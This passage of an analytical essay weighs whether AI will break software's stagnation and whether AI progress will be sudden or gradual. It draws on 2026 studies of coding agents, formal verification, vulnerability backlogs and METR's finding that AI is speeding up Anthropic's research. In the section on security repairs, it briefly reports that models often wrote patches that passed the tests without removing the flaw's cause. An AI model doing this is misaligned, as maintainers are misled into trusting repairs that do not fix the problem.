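But producing code faster creates new work. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering. Sixteen said they now implemented things faster and none said slower, but they also had to spend effort evaluating what the agents produced. One said that writing code had never been the slow part.

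Agents spend little of their time writing code. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) measured how they built systems that answer questions by first looking up documents. Three of the four models spent less than 10% of their time on coding and 60 to 77% on testing, including waits for tests to finish. Testing can take less time, though. The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, launched the most tests but waited only about a quarter of an hour per build, compared with roughly three hours for two older models.

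### Deciding what is wanted

A program can run without errors and still not do what its user wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls this the intent gap and gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. A language model typically writes the version that keeps one copy, and a user who wanted the other may not notice.

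Skill at programming can't supply details missing from a request, but a network can help get them from the user. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a research system that writes several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ and has the user judge whether a particular output is right. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The trial used small benchmark problems, but it suggests that better tools can reduce the work of specifying software as well as coding it.

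How much work better networks could save people depends on how well the networks can identify which of their guesses are doubtful. Suppose a request for a new system leaves 10,000 decisions open. At a minute each, a person would need about four working weeks to make them. If a network could guess 95% of them correctly and flag the rest, the person would need little more than a day. If it guessed just as well but couldn't identify the doubtful guesses, the system would contain 500 wrong decisions that nobody knew about.

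Users also change their minds after trying a program, as Brooks argued. If code were free to produce, a hotel could try ten booking pages instead of one. But it would still need enough guests to use each page before it knew which worked best, and a better network can't make guests book more often.

In old systems, the only complete record of what people want may be the program itself. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice it means whatever CPython, its main implementation, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and prove things about them. By November, 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16% of the total, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. For many smaller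 oddities, though, someone has to decide whether the behaviour is a mistake or something that existing programs rely on.

### Checking that the program does it

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input within stated limits, but it has historically taken experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that it now takes much less effort. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

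OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee is limited to 239 points of entry into the libraries and to inputs under 64 megabytes, and that it applies to a mathematical model of the machine.

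Claude could do this for so many libraries partly because "the program must not crash" means much the same for all of them. But checking for crashes won't reveal that a bank's program pays the wrong interest. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls behaviour that breaks a program's implicit rules a "logic bug", and automated tools seldom detect such bugs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Networks can evidently infer some of these rules, but the program's owner may still have to confirm that they inferred the right ones.

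Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that proofs have become easier to produce, which has moved the bottleneck to writing specifications and modelling the program correctly. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but Lahiri gives an example that supports it. Expert reviewers gave a "strong" rating to a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

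Project size was also still a problem in August 2026. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents could write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects with several modules each. The agents were good enough at individual proofs but struggled to organise a whole project.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Three months later, a much larger project showed what networks can do when the goal is exact. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, Lean's community library, had nearly two million lines at the start of the year.

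Mathematicians certified the proof within a day, although nobody had read it. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did it:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
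4. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, verified the logic.

Only the statement needed human judgment, and people had supplied that in advance.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Rewriting ordinary software on that scale would be very risky, because nobody could be sure that the new version preserved everything users relied on. Here the theorems stayed identical, and Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted the new version after five hours. Networks can therefore remove complexity as well as add it, at least where a computer can check whether the result is still correct.

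A proof is much easier to maintain than a banking system, however. It has no users who change their minds and no tax rules to follow, and once it is correct it stays correct. Checkers also don't help if someone states the theorem wrongly. This happens even in mathematics, where people are unusually careful to say exactly what they mean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

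The proof is also hard to understand. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. A company might be content with working software that nobody understands, but only if agents can reliably make the next change.

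### Queues for review and repair

AI has become very good at finding security flaws in software, but the people who deal with those flaws haven't kept up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them.

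In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger where Anthropic records these flaws. By 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

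At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to fix the 4,866. That is implausible, so the ledger is probably a poor record of repairs. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own products, and these repairs never appear in the ledger. There is clearly a backlog, since Anthropic calls human review its bottleneck, but the ledger's figure of 217 fixes exaggerates it.

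Queues can get longer quite suddenly. In the simplest model, reports arrive at random at an average rate λ, a team handles them at an average rate μ, and the average time from arrival to completion is

1 / (μ − λ)

A team that can handle ten reports a week finishes each one in about a day and a half if five arrive a week. If nine arrive, each report takes a week, and if 9.9 arrive, each takes ten weeks. At eleven a week, the backlog grows for as long as that rate continues. A modest improvement in finding flaws can therefore push a team past its capacity and slow its work.

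One response is to skip the human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* sends findings straight to projects that sign up for them, though Anthropic warns that many projects are already overwhelmed with reports. VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. Six were real but minor, and nine were awaiting assessment. Curl's maintainers had to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise have done.

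Agents could also write the repairs. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious and complicated flaws. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models would probably do better, and most flaws are simpler than these. But a team that can't trust a repair has to review it, which adds to the work already waiting for review.

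The same thing happens with ordinary changes. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites a report by Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that adopted AI merged 98% more changes but review time rose by 91%. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey at one organisation, 55% of respondents said they had to deal with colleagues' work that they suspected AI had generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Agents that reviewed changes as reliably as experienced programmers would relieve most of this burden, but the people responsible for a system would first need evidence that the agents were that reliable.

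### Getting people to adopt changes

Even a well-tested change has no effect until people use it. When programmers strongly imitate one another, that can hold back even a better practice. People also delay some changes for good reasons. A bank may release new software to a few customers first because some faults appear only in use. An error in the year-end accounts, for example, might not show up until December.

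Networks could shorten some of these delays. An agent might simulate a year of transactions overnight, or convert a company's old files so its staff lose less by switching. Organisations can also learn quickly. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes two annual surveys by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. In 2024, teams that used more AI tended to deliver software more slowly. In 2025, they tended to deliver more, although their software was still less stable. The surveys can't show whether teams had learned to use the tools or the tools had improved, but a bottleneck that eases within a year is unlikely to be permanent.

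### Could language models deepen the stagnation?

Valverde and colleagues fear that reliance on language models will make software more uniform. Part of their evidence is a decline in contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Later models would have fewer public answers to learn from. Having fewer answers may matter less now that coding agents can read a new tool's documentation, run the tool and see what happens.

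To measure how repetitive games for the Atari 2600 had become before the market crashed in 1983, Valverde and colleagues estimated the complexity of the code as

K(x) ≈ −log m(x)

where m(x) is the probability that a random program would produce the pattern x. With logarithms to base 2, a pattern with a probability of one in a thousand has a complexity of about 10, and one with a probability of one in a million has about 20. Simple, repetitive code scores low. As developers released more and more Atari games between 1977 and 1982, the average complexity fell. The Commodore VIC-20, a home computer of the same period, also gained and then lost games, but their code stayed complex. Valverde and colleagues attribute its decline to a better successor, the Commodore 64.

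The VIC-20 shows that a platform can decline without its code becoming simpler, but two machines are too few to show that copying caused the Atari crash. A flood of games might have ruined the market even if every one had been original. Complexity is also different from labour, and the games probably took less work to write because their code was copied. Some uniformity is desirable within a large system, since maintainers want new code to follow the conventions of the old.

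Valverde and colleagues also warn of model collapse, in which models that train on their own output lose diversity and accuracy. The imitation model from earlier helps to show how this could happen. Suppose 90% of programs use a common method and 10% a rarer one, and each new model learns only from the output of the last. If r is the ratio of rare to common, a model that favours popular methods changes it to

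r^J

With J at 1.2, the rare method's share falls from 10% to 6.7% after one generation and to 0.4% after five.

Testing the code can prevent this. If the rare method passes tests twice as often and developers train only on code that passes, the new ratio is 2r^J. When J is 1.2, the rare method then spreads if its share starts above about 3% and otherwise dies out. In this simple model, testing saves a good method if it already has some users, but not if it is newly invented. A steady supply of new human code would help, and so would agents that look for methods outside their training data.

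Recent evidence shows both imitation and invention. *Aether.jl* (2026) describes how researchers and agents built a program that simulates gas and dust in three dimensions. The agents tended to add heavy frameworks common in general software, such as a flexible task scheduler where a fixed sequence of steps was enough. The researchers corrected them and, in 38 of 60 sessions, turned corrections into design documents or permanent rules for the project. This is the kind of imitation that Valverde and colleagues worry about, but experts could spot and stop it.

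In mathematics, models have gone beyond repeating known results. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function. Its first 650 ideas all failed. An employee who wasn't a mathematician told it to try again, and it then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. According to Torres, one number theorist said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Recombining old ideas can therefore produce something very new.

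Mathematics has a great advantage here, because a checker can easily reject 650 bad ideas. When an agent chooses the structure of a banking system, nobody may discover for years that an unusual design would have been better. Imitation is therefore most dangerous in the design of large systems, where a familiar choice is easy to defend and nobody quickly learns what the alternative would have achieved.

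### Learned networks in place of written programs

For some jobs, developers could stop writing programs and train a network to do the work instead. Speech recognition is now largely done this way, because people can supply recordings with transcripts much more easily than they can write rules for recognising words. Training works less well for a bank's tax calculations, where the rules are arbitrary and a new rule may have no past examples for a network to learn from.

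A learned network can also be hard to change. To update a tax rate in a well-written program, a programmer changes one number. In a network, thousands of weights may affect the calculation, and many of them may affect other calculations too. In effect, nearly every part depends on every other, which programmers try to avoid in written code. After retraining the network, its owner would have to check that nothing else had changed.

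Showing by tests alone that a network rarely fails takes a great many tests. If a network fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes all n random tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that it fails less often than p, a tester needs about 3/p tests in a row without a failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means about three million tests, which the tester has to repeat after every retraining.

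Researchers can already look inside networks to some extent, as Baherwani and colleagues did when they traced a sudden new ability to a few attention heads. Software can also be checkable even when it is very large, since the 17-million-line proof passed every check before anyone understood it. But each line of that proof had an exact meaning, and the checkers had an exact statement to compare the proof with. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means to understand speech correctly, so a network for understanding speech would remain hard to verify even if its owner could inspect every weight.

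Developers can avoid much of the problem by using learned networks only where they can't write the rules. A network might read the figures on a handwritten invoice, for instance, while an ordinary program checks that they add up and calculates the tax.

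## What are the arguments for a sudden break and for gradual improvement?

A sudden break in AI could mean that one new model is far more capable than the one before it. It could also mean that AI research keeps speeding up without any single leap, or that the world's software changes quickly after years in which AI barely affected it. An argument for one of these often does little to support the others. For example, banks could be slow to use a far more capable model, and the first model they trust could be only slightly better than the one before it.

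### The missing part

AI might improve suddenly when it gains one missing ability that its other abilities depend on, just as fitting a missing gearbox makes the rest of a car useful. Suppose a coding agent can read, write and test code but can't tell when it has misunderstood a request. Someone then has to check everything it does, so its other skills save little work. Adding the ability to notice misunderstandings could make the agent far more valuable within a single release.

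Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, rejected this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He replied that people who lack a good part usually make do with a bad one. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, he argued, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that will already have changed the economy by the time the better one arrives. He made the testable prediction that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

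Coding agents have fitted Christiano's account of gradual improvement fairly well so far. They already have a poor version of the missing ability, because they can run tests and try again, and companies make up for the rest by paying people to review the code. The argument for a sudden break works only if the missing part has no useful poor version. Induction heads come close to meeting that condition, but even small networks form them, and nobody has identified a comparable part that today's agents lack.

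### Better minds that make better minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for a sudden break in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thought the most important quantity was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much better minds become when their own work goes into improving them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the term.

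Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but only humans build cities. He saw no sign that each further improvement was much harder to evolve. If a modest change in a brain can increase ability so much, a modest improvement in an AI might too.

Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology. An ape slightly better at engineering gained almost nothing from it, so easy improvements in that ability didn't happen until conditions changed, and then they came quickly. But AI companies look for useful abilities all the time and should find the easy improvements early. His reading of the comparison with chimpanzees seems the better one. Brains also changed in structure as they grew, and humans accumulate knowledge from one another, so we can't use the comparison to separate the effect of size from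 the effects of design and culture.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on one test. By early 2022 Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast, favouring it by about two to one. It is also more evidence that progress is fast than that it comes in sudden jumps, because two companies reaching the same standard in the same month looks more like a fast trend than a lone breakthrough.

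### When AI improves AI

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of about 1.0006 more, so the reaction grew. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI research has a similar threshold. It considers a scenario in which AI systems do all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stays fixed.

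In Forethought's model, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing it. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the last, is therefore

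2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers finish it in 0.79 of the time. Progress speeds up. When r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the model gives:

| r | Time for two doublings | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
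|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 days | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 60 days | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.5 | 54 days | 100 days | 131 days |

The three cases differ enormously after ten doublings but hardly at all after two, so an outside observer would at first find it hard to tell whether progress was taking off or about to slow. Even with r at 0.7, the gain would be 32-fold in under a year, which is very fast.

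If r stayed at 1.5, the formula would give infinite progress within about five months. But r must fall as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows, and nobody knows how far off that limit is.

Forethought collected estimates of r from several fields. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Allowing for improvements that these estimates don't include, such as new abilities and better methods after the main training, Forethought guessed that r for AI software was between 1 and 4.

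All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments they could run. Assuming a fixed supply of chips, Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2, which puts the threshold of 1 well inside the range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that the estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a trained model runs. Nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

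Another objection is that a large model takes months to train, so generations of AI can't follow one another every few days. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could train in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Training time would then delay the acceleration but not prevent it, as long as each run can be shorter than the last.

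Doubling AI's efficiency may also not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because a million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one excellent researcher would have. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore requires that research make AI both cheaper to run and more capable, each fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Some gains, such as those from removing duplicated text from training data, can be made only once.

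A weaker version of the argument needs no threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the research effort AI can supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort was growing about 4% a year. At those rates, AI's contribution would soon dominate even if its growth slowed greatly. The comparison assumes that AI effort can substitute for human effort, which is disputed for tasks that depend on judgment.

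None of this requires a sudden improvement in any one model. Forethought says its analysis relies only on ordinary improvements feeding back into research. The analysis also holds hardware fixed, so larger networks do not drive the loop, although developers could use some of the savings to build them. If such a loop made complex software cheap, the outcome would match the hypothesis, but larger networks would not be the main cause.

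### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, thought that a capable mind was a large collection of separate skills and tools. Overall progress would then be the sum of many small improvements. If an ability has a hundred equally important parts, doubling the quality of one part raises the average by only 1%. Companies also copy and buy one another's improvements, so Hanson expected no single project to leave the rest of the world far behind.

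Yudkowsky objected that a general method can improve many skills at once. The results of reasoning training partly support both men. The training raised scores on many tests, but the gain equalled only about nine months of progress. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model about four months after OpenAI's first, so an important idea evidently doesn't always give its inventor a long lead.

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, gave a different reason for slow progress, a "complexity brake": the further scientists get in understanding a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because machine intelligence also needed much better software, and software had not improved exponentially. On their argument,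 the stagnation of software was a reason to doubt that AI would break through at all.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied the same month. He cited a linear programming problem in production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by about 43,000, for a combined 43-million-fold improvement. The algorithms therefore doubled in speed roughly every year. Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, since it repeats the same patterns many times and a compressed human genome is only about 50 million bytes.

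Kurzweil was right that some software improves very quickly, but his example, linear programming, is a problem that can be stated exactly. Forethought reports an r of 1.1 for that field, so even there progress took growing amounts of research. Allen and Greaves underestimated how far AI could get without a theory of the brain. Training lets developers build networks they don't understand, so the complexity brake didn't stop language models. It may still slow the search for better training methods, which would appear in the feedback model as a falling r.

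Complexity might even make larger AI systems worse. In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI could pass a critical point beyond which its performance levels off or becomes erratic, as a brain does in a seizure. They simulated an AI system and defined its complexity as the weighted average of its scores on several tests. They programmed the scores to fluctuate more once that average exceeded a set threshold.

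The instability was therefore an assumption, and the simulation only showed its consequences. Counting test scores as complexity also means that any model becomes "too complex" by getting better. The best overall scores of real models have kept rising since 2024. Susnjak and colleagues can answer that the threshold is higher still, but their paper does not measure where it might be.

### Slow adoption

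The organisations that run large systems would still have to adopt even a very capable AI. The usual precedent for slow adoption is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

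The delay was mainly due to the need to rebuild factories, not to the motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger savings came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. That meant a new factory, and few owners would tear down one that still made money.

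Companies don't need new buildings to use AI, and they can start using a model on the day it comes out. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's rate had changed. Revenue also measures what companies buy, not how well they use it. A bank that gives its programmers agents but keeps its old approval process may gain little from them, like the owner who kept the shafts.

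Slow adoption can still end in a sudden effect. American manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, as many factories reorganised around electric power, which had itself improved gradually. Software could also improve suddenly even if the networks improve only gradually. The example of electricity is a poor reason to expect this soon, because the wait was so long, but AI agents might shorten the wait by doing much of the reorganising themselves.

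### What METR found at Anthropic

The feedback loop was mostly theoretical until 5 November 2026, when METR published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models.

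Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

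That last finding makes a sudden increase in scale an unlikely cause of the acceleration. The release record also looks less like a jump when more data is included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest one step, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. With the unreleased models added, the scores follow a steeper slope. Infrequent releases make steady improvement look like a series of jumps. If a company's models improve by two points a month and it releases one every six months, the public sees leaps of 12 points.

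It is harder to say how far to trust the estimate. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the attribution to AI. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean the true acceleration was smaller, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

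AI also has an advantage on these tasks because they have clear answers. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also judged that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

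Taken at face value, a doubled pace implies a much larger gain for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If s is the share that algorithms normally contribute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace means speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of

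(1 + s)/s

The factor is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments gets no extra boost, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, she suggests the current figure might be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

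The agreement gives limited reassurance. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The calculation also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would take 21 times as much labour if labour's weight is 30%, 6 times as much at 50%, and under 4 times as much at 70%.

The assessment does not by itself show that r is above 1, because adding many AI researchers speeds up progress at first whatever r is, just as hiring would. The test is whether progress keeps accelerating after that without ever more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers each stage of the loop. Better models have added more research labour than he had expected. That labour roughly doubled the pace of progress before a shortage of compute limited it, which rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks.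 Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some better algorithms may work only at larger scales. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot build on this finding because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

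### Forecasts

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

The group then moved its forecasts earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the forecasts little.

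On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team without AI. Their simple extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

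Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In September, before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam argued the sceptical side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

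These dates deserve attention, but they are not independent, because most of them rely on the same work at one company. They also need wide margins of error, given the forecasters' record. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR that it was. By that measure, the world had gone from behind the *AI 2027* scenario to five months ahead of it. The model greatly underestimated this speedup, and it could overestimate later ones.

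The forecasts are also about research inside AI companies. Such a company can measure its results, tolerates failed experiments and employs people who want to use the newest model, while a bank changing its payment system has none of these advantages. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, predicting when large systems would become cheap to change would require a separate forecast, which none of these groups gives.

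### Telling the cases apart

Better measurements could settle much of the argument. The kinds of sudden change would leave different traces:

| Kind of change | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|
| A jump caused by a larger network | Among networks trained in the same way, one size gains on many tasks at once, even where scoring gives partial credit, and repeated training runs agree |
| A continuous acceleration | Equal improvements take less and less time, and unreleased models fill the gaps between public ones |
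| A sudden effect on the world's software | Many organisations need far fewer hours for each accepted change to large, old systems, whether or not any model jumped |

A jump in ability will be the hardest to establish. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale with units of constant size. A company could partly avoid this problem by testing whether the same jump appears on several unrelated tasks. It would also have to publish results for networks of different sizes trained on the same data, which the leading companies seldom do for their largest models.

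The most informative evidence about the feedback loop would be the pace of progress at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing. If efficiency there doubled five or six times, each time faster than the last, r would almost certainly be above 1, but two fast doublings would be very weak evidence.

Progress in software is easier to measure than progress in intelligence, because everyone understands hours and money. A company could record the time people spend specifying, writing, reviewing and repairing each change to a large system, starting before it adopted a new model and continuing for several years. A fall in coding time alone, or a good first year, would not be enough to show that the stagnation had ended.
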